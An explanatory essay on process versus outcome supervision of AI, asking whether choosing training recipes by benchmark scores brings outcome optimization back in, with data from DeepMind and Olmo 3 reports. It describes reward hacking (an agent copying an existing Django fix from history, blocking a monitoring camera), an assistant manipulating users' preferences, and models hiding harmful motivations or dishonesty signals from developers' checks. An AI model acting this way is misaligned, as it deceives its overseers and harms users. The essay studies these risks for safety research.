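# Choosing training recipes by benchmark results: how much outcome optimization it adds to process-supervised AI

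## Process supervision, outcome supervision and training recipes

In process supervision, an overseer trains an AI system by judging whether each step of its work is good, without looking at the result. Outcome supervision scores only the final result and reinforces whatever led to a high score. Advocates of process supervision expect it to make AI systems safer, because a system that isn't rewarded for good results has no incentive to fake them. But developers usually train several models with different set-ups, measure how well they perform, often on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and keep the best one. Results therefore help determine which model people use, even if the training itself didn't use any results.

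### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The policy, which is the trained model seen as a rule for choosing the next step or action, makes many attempts at a task. A reward function turns each attempt into numbers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts rewards that arrive later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, write the quantity that the policy should maximize at step i in roughly this form:

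r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward, E an average over the ways the attempt may continue, and γ a number no greater than 1 that shrinks distant rewards. The part in brackets lets training reinforce an action that earns no immediate reward but sets one up several steps later. This is how models trained by reinforcement learning become able to plan, and their plans can include ones that no designer had in mind.

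A school math problem shows how outcome and process supervision differ. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes one model's solution. The first step correctly multiplies three outings by two masks to get 6 masks a day. The next step includes the phrases "goes out 6 face masks every day" and "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, which is the correct answer. The researchers chose this solution because it was bad, and it came from a model trained only on final answers.

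Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks. In the notation of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outcome reward is 1 if a checking program finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise, so the reasoning does not enter the formula. A process reward is a sum with one score per step, r₁ + r₂ + …. The score for step t depends only on the problem and the steps up to t. An overseer who scores this way approves the multiplication of outings by masks and rejects the sentence about two days in a day, whatever the final answer is. The two methods also differ on failed solutions. A failed solution with nine sound steps and one slip gets 0 under outcome supervision, which gives the training algorithm no information about where the slip is.

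Uesato and colleagues measured these separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step. The mask solution adds to trace error but not to final-answer error. Their outcome-trained and process-trained models differed mainly in trace error.

### Reward models and best-of-N

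People cannot grade every step a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to do the grading. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether the final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step for correctness.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built an early ORM, which they called a verifier, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the label. The mask solution would be labelled "correct" under this method, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that it lets some flawed reasoning through. Labels for a PRM are harder to obtain. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and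 collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. If a PRM gave the two mask steps 0.95 and 0.05, the solution would score just under 0.05. An ORM that predicted its own labels perfectly would score the same solution near 1, although Uesato and colleagues found that, in grade-school maths, real ORMs also react to faulty steps.

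Developers can use either kind of reward model as the source of reward in reinforcement learning, where its scores change the policy's weights. They can also use it for best-of-N, which leaves the weights unchanged. The policy generates N solutions, and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the answer. Cobbe and colleagues usually set N to 100. When they raised it, accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the wider search finding wrong solutions that the reward model scored highly.

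A process reward model (PRM) can be trained on data from outcome supervision. For this reason, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) uses the terms PRM and outcome reward model (ORM) only for types of reward model, not for types of supervision. For example, developers can derive step scores from records of which solutions succeeded, and a PRM built this way brings information about results into training that looks process-based. PRMs are also learned models that make errors. *VeriGate* (2026) describes them as open to bias and exploitation, and outcome rewards as hard to exploit when the program that checks the answer is trustworthy. Outcome supervision may well be more reliable on problems with checkable answers, so the safety case for process supervision rests on tasks where no trustworthy check exists.

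### Reward hacking and the safety claim

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well but that the designer would reject if they understood it. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training AI agents, describes a model that was asked to repair a fault in Django, a widely used web framework. The model looked through the project's stored history of changes, found the existing fix and used it. An agent can pass every test this way without working out a repair. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes hacks that exploit a flawed scoring rule from hacks that exploit a gap in the training environment, and the Django case is mostly the second kind. The developers closed the gap by deleting the history that exposed the fix. Farquhar and colleagues call this "patching" and point out that it works only when the overseer can detect the bad behaviour.

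Process supervision is supposed to help where detection fails. Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. both cite Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay in which Stuhlmüller and Byun explain why their organisation builds process-based systems. They argue that long-term objectives, such as avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them, are hard to write down, so developers optimize a stand-in measure. No such measure fully separates things that seem good from things that are good. As AI systems grow more capable, more effort goes into raising the measure, and if the easiest way to raise it is to corrupt a sensor or an institution, Stuhlmüller and Byun expect this to happen eventually. They propose building systems from components whose roles people understand, and choosing each component because there are good arguments that it will fill its role. Engineers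 similarly trusted the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold because they understood the plan and the modules. Stuhlmüller and Byun call the approach "safety by construction", since there is no outcome measure for the system to game.

Uesato and colleagues make a narrower argument about tampering, in which a system corrupts the feedback it learns from. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observe in *Specification gaming* that every objective has a physical form, such as a computer file or the preferences in somebody's head, which a system acting in the world can alter. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximize its users' total satisfaction. It may nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, because their satisfaction will increase its later reward. If users instead rate each action by itself, the nudge may still change what they want later, but that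 change doesn't affect the reward for the nudge, so training does not favour nudging. Uesato and colleagues also suspect that maths understates the difference between the two kinds of supervision, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulation may well raise the satisfaction that users report.

The claim concerns incentives. Farquhar and colleagues, who support it, note that removing the incentive for a long-running hack does not guarantee that a model will never attempt one, because its habits may come from elsewhere in training. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, a critical essay first published in 2023, accepts that process supervision will teach a system to propose steps that look better to the overseer than they are, but considers this much less dangerous than rewarding a system for quietly gathering power. The essay's larger objection is that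 a system may develop long-term goals of its own while learning to please the overseer, which process supervision does little to prevent.

According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, training selects some patterns of behaviour over others, and process supervision works by ensuring that outcomes do not cause the selection. One can check this condition. It fails, even within a single training run, if the algorithm credits early steps with the scores of later ones, as the ordinary formula above does, or if the overseer looks at results before grading. Uesato and colleagues mention graders who appear to judge a step but actually defer to how such steps turned out. They write that whether training counts as process-based depends on the "broader data-providing procedure", which the code often does not fully describe.

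### What a recipe contains and who chooses it

A recipe is everything that developers decide about a training run, both before and after the training algorithm runs. It consists of the supervision scheme, the prompt that instructs an AI overseer, the mix of training data, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which governs the size of each weight update) and the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, that they keep. The technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a language model from the chip company NVIDIA, shows how detailed a recipe can be. The developers planned for 20 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, raised the learning rate over the first 200 billion and lowered it over the last 5 trillion. They prepared one data mix that favoured variety and a later one that favoured quality.

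Choices shape the finished model at three levels. At the lowest level, within a run, the training algorithm uses the reward or another training signal to select the direction of each weight update, many thousands of times. The safety claim for process supervision is about this level.

The next level up is the choice of a checkpoint from a run. Developers save many copies of a model during a run, and the last is not always the best. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the developers merged checkpoints in many ways and kept a merged model that balanced knowledge, maths and code well. Developers can choose checkpoints by benchmark accuracy or by validation loss, which is the model's prediction error on text held back from training. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a study of training with scarce Arabic text, compares the two. Within a run, choosing by loss gave checkpoints that were close to the best. Loss was a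 poor guide between runs, because larger models trained only on the scarce text reached a lower loss but hardly improved in benchmark accuracy. Developers may therefore keep different models depending on which measure they use. Selection by results also happens in process-supervised training. Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds and kept the one with the lowest final-answer error.

The highest level is recipe selection across runs, which means comparing several recipes or checkpoints by a measured result and keeping the best. *Olmix* (2026), which presents the data-mixing method for the open language model Olmo 3, reports that developers usually adjust the proportions of training data by hand or search through them exhaustively, sometimes over many training runs and thousands of hours of computing. Other methods predict how well each mix would perform and propose the one with the best forecast.

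A developer can use the same procedure to choose between supervision schemes. Suppose the developer writes two prompts for an AI overseer that grades maths steps, and trains one model under each. Neither run rewards correct final answers. The developer then gives both models the same benchmark and keeps the prompt whose model gets more final answers right. If the overseer accepts the sentence about two days in a day under one of the prompts, the 12 earns no reward during training, but it still counts in that prompt's favour when the developer compares the two.

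Stuhlmüller and Byun's list of outcome supervision could cover choosing training recipes by benchmark results, since it includes both training weights and automatically searching for network designs and hyperparameters that give a low validation loss. They expect most real systems to fall between process and outcomes, and think that small amounts of outcome-based optimization would probably do no great harm. However, the safety claim depends on keeping outcomes out of the selection, so it is unclear how much of it remains if developers use measured results to decide which checkpoint and recipe to keep.

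## The argument that choosing recipes by results is outcome optimization

Written out in full, the worry about recipe selection is an argument with four premises:

1. Process supervision is safe because outcomes do not shape the system.
2. Developers choose recipes by outcomes.
3. Choosing by outcomes is a form of optimizing for them.
4. Optimization at the level of recipes has effects like those of outcome training.

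If all four hold, outcome optimization returns to process-supervised AI, along with the incentive to game results.

Premise 2 is the easiest to establish, because developers publish accounts of how they choose recipes. Premises 2 and 3 together imply that outcomes do shape process-supervised systems, which removes the reason premise 1 gives for thinking them safe. The argument still needs premise 4 to give a reason to believe these systems are dangerous.

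### Two versions of process supervision

Whether recipe selection conflicts with premise 1 depends on what "process supervision" means. Stuhlmüller and Byun want each part of a system to be there for reasons that people understand. The designer breaks a long task into short subtasks that each make sense alone, and people give demonstrations and feedback for each one. Their example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each study has a population similar to that person, is a randomized trial, and has an acceptable risk of bias. It discards the studies that fail these checks and combines the rest.

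Stuhlmüller and Byun distinguish broadly between optimizing something for how well it works in practice and judging whether it is structurally the right thing to do. By this standard, keeping a recipe because it scored best is an outcome-based choice. They also sketch how a process-based system could stay process-based. One part of the system might propose changing some weights merely because the change improves overall results, and another part would examine the proposal and reject it if the components would no longer have clear roles. A recipe change supported only by a benchmark score would face the same examination.

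However, their standard is a matter of degree. They accept "small amounts of outcome-based optimization" and concede that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because each layer uses whatever numbers make the whole network work well. They are concerned about training that makes the parts lose their meaning. For example, MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human data, has a part that looks like a model of the world. Its designers trained all the parts jointly to maximize reward, so this part need not represent the world in a way people can interpret.

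If a developer keeps the more accurate of two iron-supplement systems, each part of the winner still has the job its designer gave it. If the developer instead searches through thousands of automatically generated systems, the winner may contain parts whose only justification is the score. Recipe selection therefore violates Stuhlmüller and Byun's version of process supervision to the extent that the developer relies on scores instead of reasons to choose the design.

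Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI strategy, describes a different version in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022), in which an AI system earns reward when people approve of its plans, and "rarely or never" for what the plans achieve. Steven Byrnes reconstructed the mechanism in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, after a long exchange with Karnofsky. In his account, an AI system works on a project, such as developing cheaper lidar (laser distance sensing) for cars. It thinks in a closed environment, without live internet access or human contact, and then proposes a step. Occasionally the developers stop it before the step goes ahead, judge how good the step looks, and train on that judgement alone. The update affects only the system's thinking since its previous step.

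This version allows much that Stuhlmüller and Byun would rather limit, such as five hours of brainstorming that nobody can follow. But the developers must never pass a training signal through real actions and their consequences. The rule is meant to prevent a gradual slide in which a system improperly gains a little money or influence, does better at its task as a result, and receives reinforcement from people who haven't noticed.

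Recipe selection does not break this rule as Byrnes states it, because a developer who compares two finished models on a benchmark sends no update back through anything that either model did. The comparison could still defeat the rule's purpose, depending on what the developer measures. A model that answers a fixed set of maths questions has little chance to gain money or influence. But a developer might let two process-supervised agents run real businesses for a year and keep the recipe behind the more profitable one. If that agent's profit came from a fraud that nobody noticed, the choice favours fraud, even though no training signal passed through the fraud itself.

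Karnofsky's own plan includes comparing recipes. He imagines an AI company, Magma, that varies the accuracy of its supervision, the size of its models and the amount of adversarial training (training on inputs that provoke bad behaviour). Magma records how often unintended behaviour appears under each set-up and looks for patterns in which kinds of system are likely to be safe. It is therefore selecting recipes by a measured result, but that result is how often models misbehave rather than how well they do their tasks.

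Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which trains each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of its usefulness, belongs with Karnofsky's version. In an online discussion, Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that it is the same idea as in Byrnes's essay. They also proved that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence its current situation, reward and approval, but not later situations or rewards. This theorem concerns the objective within a training run, so it doesn't cover the choice of a recipe. Farquhar and colleagues themselves chose hyperparameters that worked for both MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning.

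Neither version excludes every kind of outcome. Byrnes points out that each step the system proposes is the outcome of hidden thinking, so calling this training "process-based" can look like "almost a shell game". Premise 1 is easier to defend if "outcomes" means only what happens after the step that the overseer judges. Choosing recipes by final results brings in information about such outcomes, though the way it does so counts against it only under Stuhlmüller and Byun's version.

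### From a launch decision to automated search

According to premise 3, choosing by outcomes is a form of optimizing for them. Whether that is right depends on how much the results determine. If a developer trains one process-supervised model, tests it once and releases it if it passes, the test determines whether people will use the model. It has no effect on what the model is like, so "optimization" is a strained word for this.

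The argument is less strained if the developer responds to a failure by changing the recipe and trying again. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats this loop as a source of selection in addition to reinforcement learning, and notes that the two often select for different motivations. For example, developers can credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about reward will accept, and the developers will then try to remove that tendency before release. A model that wants influence after release has a reason to refuse, since refusing keeps its motivation hidden. The loop can therefore remove some bad motivations but leave others that are better hidden.

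Choosing between two supervision schemes, such as two prompts for an overseer of maths steps, is optimization over two candidates. The developer had reasons for writing each scheme and uses the scores only to choose between them. This may favour the laxer prompt, but it cannot produce a third, even laxer one.

Fitting a few numbers to results goes further, because the results now set values that nobody proposed. Ought gives examples of this in its account of systems that lie between process and outcomes:

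| System | Outcome-based | In between | Process-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Train a retrieval network so that users rate the documents it finds highly | Split the judgement of quality into questions, but fit the weights that combine the answers to user scores | Split the judgement into questions, such as whether the author is an expert, and train a part for each |
| Question answering | Train a network to map questions to answers | Keep separate parts, but learn whichever search queries lead to highly rated final answers | Train separate parts to write queries, extract passages and summarize, each from human demonstrations or feedback |
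| Business adviser | Optimize decisions for returns or other long-term metrics | Imitate actions that people chose in advance, but use predicted long-term metrics to choose among those that look similarly good | Imitate actions that look good in advance to a supervisor with AI tools |

In the search engine, users' scores affect only how the system combines answers to questions that people wrote. If users prefer confident pages to reliable ones, the fitted weights may come to favour confidence, but the questions keep their meaning. Results have more influence in the question-answering system, because they train the part that writes the queries. Ought gives WebGPT, OpenAI's system for answering questions by searching the web, as an example. The business adviser most resembles recipe selection, because approval narrows the options and the choice among those that remain depends on a measure of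 results. Recipe selection differs in choosing a whole policy instead of a single action, and in using measured results where the adviser uses a forecast.

Automated search is the extreme case. Ought lists one form of it, the search for network designs (neural architecture search), as outcome-based. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) describes a current example of automated search, in which AI agents design post-training, the stage where developers adapt a general language model to particular uses. The agent receives a set of target domains, each with one or more benchmarks, but no training data. It has to find or construct the data and specify the training configuration within a time limit. The researchers then run a final external evaluation on the checkpoint with the highest combined score from the search.

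The paper writes the simpler, predefined search methods in roughly this form:

rₜ = Optimizer(R, Hₜ₋₁)

Here rₜ is the recipe to try in round t, R is the fixed set of recipes that the method may use, and Hₜ₋₁ is the record of earlier experiments. AI agents can go beyond a fixed set by using experimental results to propose and revise recipes. In both cases, the outcome of one training run influences the design of the next. This kind of outer optimizer adjusts recipes as a training algorithm adjusts weights, but with far fewer attempts. Premise 3 clearly holds for such an optimizer. It also holds for fitted weights, but it holds only weakly for a choice between two schemes and hardly applies to a single launch decision.

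### Pressure to optimize end to end

A developer who starts with small choices may go on to larger ones. Stuhlmüller and Byun call outcome-based optimization an "attractor", a state that systems tend to move towards and stay in. A team can begin with meaningful parts, track one overall metric, and then train all the parts together to improve it. The metric will almost always go up, but people will soon be unable to interpret the parts separately. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that process-based systems could be an attractor too, thanks to the component that rejects changes that would blur the other components' roles.

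Ivan Vendrov, commenting online on Ought's essay, agreed that such a component would work but asked why anyone would install it. In any real deployment, he argued, the people who maintain the system would "face strong pressure to optimize end-to-end for the outcome metric". He thought process-based systems had a better chance on economic grounds. For a company that makes robotic arms, combining a general vision network with a general action network would probably be much cheaper than training one network to turn camera images directly into movements, because many other companies could share the cost of training the general networks. Another commenter argued that maintainers have a reason to resist the pressure Vendrov described, because a system they optimize on a metric alone, without understanding how it gets its results, may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions.

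Stuhlmüller and Byun already give Ought's answer to the point about pressure in the essay. They expect strong pressure to optimize the components of most digital systems for overall metrics, but say it will lessen as people get better at building process-based systems. This is plausible, since a team whose process-based product already performs well gains less from retraining it end to end. But it is a forecast about competition, and the precedents they cite are discouraging. In vision and language research, end-to-end training replaced the more structured systems that came first.

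Recipe selection is an easy way to give in to this pressure because the team doesn't have to change the training signal or decide to abandon process supervision. It can still reward only approved steps while it tries more overseer prompts and keeps whichever raises the metric.

### Checking that an approved process works

Ought's builders would at some point have to look at what their process-based systems achieve to find out whether they were getting better at building them. Without some check against results, nobody knows whether the process that the overseer approves of works. This is the best reason not to treat recipe selection simply as a defect.

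Byrnes uses an example to show why approval may not be enough. An AI system designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor who has not followed the project can hardly tell. She would have to do more than recognize the proposal as reasonable. She would have to pick it out from perhaps a million similar proposals as the one that moves the project forward, because the system chooses its next step only by how it will look in an audit. Byrnes concludes that powerful AI of this kind might achieve nothing significant. He expects future AI to learn somewhat like a human brain, and warns that his conclusion may not apply to language models.

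In the discussion of MONA, a commenter similarly worried that agents would learn actions that please their judges but accomplish nothing. Farquhar and colleagues replied that the effect should be milder, at least for weak systems. If the task is to book a table, an inattentive overseer might approve a click on the restaurant's menu, but would then approve going back and clicking the booking link. The agent might be inefficient, but it would still book the table. Finding out who is right requires measuring how often agents complete their tasks.

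An agent trained for approval can still fail at its task most of the time, as one small experiment shows. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reproduced one of MONA's test environments, a grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking the camera that watches it. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a learned model of approval. In the best calibrated run the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Heath attributes the shortfall to insufficient optimization, not to a new form of cheating. A developer who checked only for reward hacking would have missed it. These were pilot runs in a toy world, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about larger systems.

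The mathematics of the problem is in *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), a paper on what AI agents can learn through interaction. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. The process value of a is the highest total of step scores that the agent can expect if it takes a and then continues as well as possible:

Q(h, a) = max E[rₜ + β·rₜ₊₁ + β²·rₜ₊₂ + …]

Here r is the overseer's score for a step and β is a discount on later scores. If β is 0, only the immediate score counts, as in MONA. An agent that maximizes Q is certain to get the best final outcome only if, for every action that is worse than the best for that outcome, some best action has a strictly higher Q. A tie breaks the guarantee because the agent may then take either action.

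Suppose an overseer scores a fluent summary 0.9 and a tedious check of the data 0.8, but the check more often leads to the right conclusion. A fully trained agent will write the summary. Because the step scores contain no sign of the error, the developers need either a good argument about which action is better or a measurement of the results to discover it.

This condition is stricter than safety requires. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will miss some brilliant strategies whose merits no overseer could foresee, so a process can fail the condition and still be the one its designers want. They may find a lower score on results acceptable, but they need to know how much lower it is. Farquhar and colleagues' own evidence that MONA produces better code than ordinary training comes from tests that were not used in the reward.

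Vendrov would give results a larger role. He thinks that if he knows what outcome developers optimized a system for, and in what environment, he can probably predict its behaviour and failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. He therefore finds it plausible that people should spend their limited supervision on specifying the outcome better. This seems most convincing where people can state the outcome well. Ought is mainly interested in tasks where people can't even observe the outcome in time, such as forecasting a vaccine's effects over decades. For these tasks, developers can only check a process on substitute tasks with quicker answers, and a good score on those is weaker evidence that the process works on the real task.

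Developers can also check a process without choosing the highest-scoring recipe. They might set a minimum standard in advance, reject any recipe that falls short, and choose among the rest by the strength of the arguments for them. Karnofsky gives a reason to keep some checks out of training altogether. If developers can read signs of dishonesty in a model's internal state and penalize those signs during training, the model may learn to hide them. If they use the method only for testing, it will probably reveal whatever problems exist. When an audit finds a problem, Karnofsky wants the company to look for fundamental improvements to its methods, not just penalize the behaviour. Even so, a company that keeps revising its methods until audits find no problems is selecting recipes by audit results.

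### Whether the pressure exists, is large or is dangerous

The claims that some outcome pressure exists, that it is large, and that it is dangerous each need their own evidence.

Developers apply some outcome pressure whenever recipes produce models with different scores and they act on the difference, even if they only compare two prompts once. This is almost true by definition and follows from premises 2 and 3 alone.

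The amount of optimization pressure depends on how many recipes the developers compare, how much the resulting models differ, and whether each result guides the next attempt. Choosing by score between two prompts that produce nearly identical models adds very little pressure, while an agent that revises data, prompts and hyperparameters over many rounds can add much more.

The danger depends on how the winning models get their scores. If a developer searches through hundreds of recipes for the one whose model best solves problems with computer-checked proofs, that strong pressure may be harmless as long as the checker is sound. Even weak pressure may be dangerous, as when the choice between just the two business agents put a fraudulent one into use. Selecting for a low rate of misbehaviour can also improve safety, provided that the models have not merely become better at hiding it.

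Premise 4 is a claim about both size and danger, and the rest of the argument does not settle it. One reason to doubt it is that a developer who chooses among finished models can keep only behaviour that some training run has already produced, while outcome training can build up a hack through many small rewarded changes. But an automated search varies the recipes that scored well, so if a recipe slightly encourages a hack, later versions of it may encourage the hack more.

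## How developers choose recipes in practice

Some developers publish how many recipes they compare and what they measure when they choose. Early research on process supervision for language models included such records. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues published the first full comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task. They also reported how they made many of their choices, several of which they based on final answers.

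### The first comparison of the two kinds of supervision

The researchers, who worked at DeepMind, trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on 7,118 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems with whole-number answers. They tested it on another 1,319. A program could measure final-answer error by comparing each answer with the correct one, but people had to measure trace error. For each of ten models, they read its solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly and looked for the first major mistake in the reasoning.

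In the most process-based method, the model learned to imitate complete solutions that people had written. In the most outcome-based method, the model saw five worked examples, wrote its own solutions to the training problems, and then trained on the ones that reached the correct answer.

Other models went through reinforcement learning with a reward model. In the version that used a process reward model (PRM), the policy proposed 96 next steps, the PRM picked the best, and this repeated until the solution was complete. The policy then learned to imitate these solutions. The procedure did not check whether the final answer was correct.

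For the test, each model wrote 96 solutions to every problem. The researchers then picked one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model. The main results were:

| Training | Method of picking a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
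| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model (ORM) | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The model trained on final answers got nearly as many answers right as the one trained on human solutions, but it was much more likely to reach them through a faulty step. The trace errors are rough estimates, because the raters often disagreed. The trace error for the model trained on PRM scores was 0.5% if both raters had to find a mistake and 7.1% if one was enough. The table is good evidence that training on final answers alone leads to worse reasoning, but its estimates are too rough to rank the best three models.

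### How the researchers made their own choices

To produce these results, Uesato and colleagues had to settle many details of the recipe, and they gave the basis for each of the following choices:

| Choice | What they did | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which of five rounds of reinforcement learning to keep | Kept the best round | Final-answer error on the test set |
| Whether the reward model should pick each step or a full solution at test time | Full solution | Picking each step raised final-answer error by 1 to 2 points |
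| How to use the reward model's scores | Added up the scores of solutions that shared an answer | Final-answer error about 1 point lower than with the top-scoring solution |
| Which checkpoint of the reward model to keep | Best one in the first 2,000 training steps | Validation loss |
| When to stop imitation training | When the loss began to rise | Validation loss |
| Whether to retrain the reward model between rounds, after imitation training | Kept it fixed | No significant difference in early trials |
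| Whether to reuse solutions from earlier rounds | Only after imitation training | Without it, early solutions contained many wrong steps |
| How to start training the PRM | From the ORM's weights | Few human labels |

The researchers also chose among five rounds for the model trained on PRM scores. They made this choice using the same 1,319 problems that gave the published error rate, so the 12.9% is probably slightly too low.

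The researchers published trace errors only for the versions they kept, so it is unclear whether the choice affected the model's reasoning. A trace error of 3.8% gives no sign of harm. But maths is a mild test, since a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

The researchers dropped the method of picking each step separately at test time because of its results, although it would have been closer to the idea of process supervision. This decision changed how they used the finished model but not how they trained it. They also argued for human step labels partly on the basis of final answers. A process reward model trained on labels from a simple matching rule gave a final-answer error of 15.9%, compared with 14.1% for the one trained on human labels.

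Validation loss can measure process or outcomes, depending on whether the labels mark correct steps or correct final answers. A PRM's labels mark steps, so choosing one by validation loss is consistent with process supervision. But this PRM started from an ORM's weights, so it had already learned from final answers. The researchers also collected its labels only on problems where the majority answer was wrong.

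The decision about reusing earlier solutions is different because the researchers justified it by its effect on the model's reasoning. They did not want the model to imitate wrong steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun ask for this kind of justification.

Cost probably explains why so many choices relied on final answers. A program can check 1,319 answers almost for free. Choosing among five rounds by trace error would have meant paying people to read five sets of 200 solutions for every model.

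### Data mixes and trial runs

Developers now compare far more recipes. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give one of the most detailed public accounts in *Olmo 3*. They built a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, code that passes tests, and replies that another language model rates highly, so the model is not process-supervised. However, its developers' methods for choosing a recipe would work just as well with process supervision.

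The first stage of training used about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. To set the proportions, the team used the method from *Olmix*:

1. They trained many tiny models, with 30 million parameters each, on different random mixes. Their rule of thumb was five models for each type of data, so a mix of 24 web topics would need about 120.
2. They measured how much probability each tiny model gave to the correct answers of benchmark questions.
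3. For each task, they fitted a formula that predicts this measure from the mix.
4. They searched for the mix with the best average prediction, within limits on how often to repeat scarce data.

They ran this procedure three times as new data became available. The search favoured web text on science, maths and software, and Python code over Java. In a trial with larger, 1-billion-parameter models, the new web mix improved the average result, although results on 13 of the 54 tasks got worse.

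The team also repeated the search with task sets that emphasized coding, maths or general questions, and each search produced a mix that was best for the skill emphasized. This is a simple and probably harmless form of outcome pressure, because the developers got a different model by changing the measure.

The next stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of higher-quality data. For maths alone, the team tested 25 data sources in 80 trial runs and kept five. A standard trial mixed 5 billion tokens from a new source with 5 billion tokens of web text, and the team compared the result with a run on web text only. The team then tested promising sources in full-size trial mixes, over five major rounds. Between the first round and the last, the average benchmark score rose from 49.7 to 53.1, and the maths score from 47.4 to 57.1.

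Benchmarks influenced the content of the data as well as its proportions. The team created one source to improve performance on the MATH benchmark, generating 100 similar problems for each of the benchmark's 7,500 training problems. The MATH score rose by 13.2 points in the trial.

The team could not settle every question by scores alone, because it also had to decide how much each skill was worth. A mix with more maths, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on maths, compared with 57.3 for the final mix. But it scored only 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology, where the final mix scored 77.4.

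A bad score can also lead developers to a fault they can understand. In one trial, the data contained special markers that separate the turns of a chat. The model began to write these markers in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0. The team traced the problem to markers the model had not seen earlier in training, not to the chat format in general, and removed those markers. The score prompted this change, but the team also had a reason for it that did not depend on the score.

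Other reports describe similar methods. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers the previous model in the series, compares six midtraining mixes. It also reports that merging three checkpoints, trained on the same data in different orders, always worked at least as well as the best single run. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each small trial run uses equal parts of the existing mix and a new data source. The Beam developers also used sudden jumps in training loss to find and filter out bad data, which didn't require a benchmark.

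The choice of data mix can make a large difference to the model. The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) compares an optimized mix with one that uses all sources equally. After the first stage of training, the average score was 49.3% with the optimized mix and 38.7% with the equal one. Equal proportions are a weak baseline, so two mixes that experts prepared carefully would probably differ by less.

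### Learning rates, checkpoints and human judgement

The Olmo 3 developers ran the later training stages several times with different settings. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the theory of this part of training, especially reinforcement learning, is less developed, so they had to find good settings by experiment. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, they tried four learning rates in parallel during fine-tuning on example solutions. They ranked the checkpoints by benchmark scores and then asked the best candidates informal questions, which they call a "vibe test". They kept a merger of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates.

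The next stage was preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. The team prepared nine data mixes by hand, compared them with a random sample, and kept the mix with the best results. Their expectations were sometimes wrong. For example, adding more coding prompts made the model worse at coding benchmarks. A team that chose its mix by reasoning alone could easily have made this mistake, which is a practical reason to look at results.

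However, the Olmo 3 team did not always keep the model with the highest score. For the version that answers without long reasoning, they limited how much longer the preferred answers in the training data could be than the rejected ones. This model did worse on maths benchmarks, but the developers almost always preferred its shorter answers in informal tests, and they chose it because it was more usable. After reinforcement learning, it also scored better on benchmarks than the alternative.

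For the final checkpoint of this version, the developers ranked candidates by average score, looked at answer length, and used the vibe test to catch faults that the benchmarks might miss. These extra checks limit the benchmarks' influence, but the developers still chose by results, because they judged finished answers and not the process that produced them. An answer that seems good but isn't could pass both the benchmarks and the vibe test.

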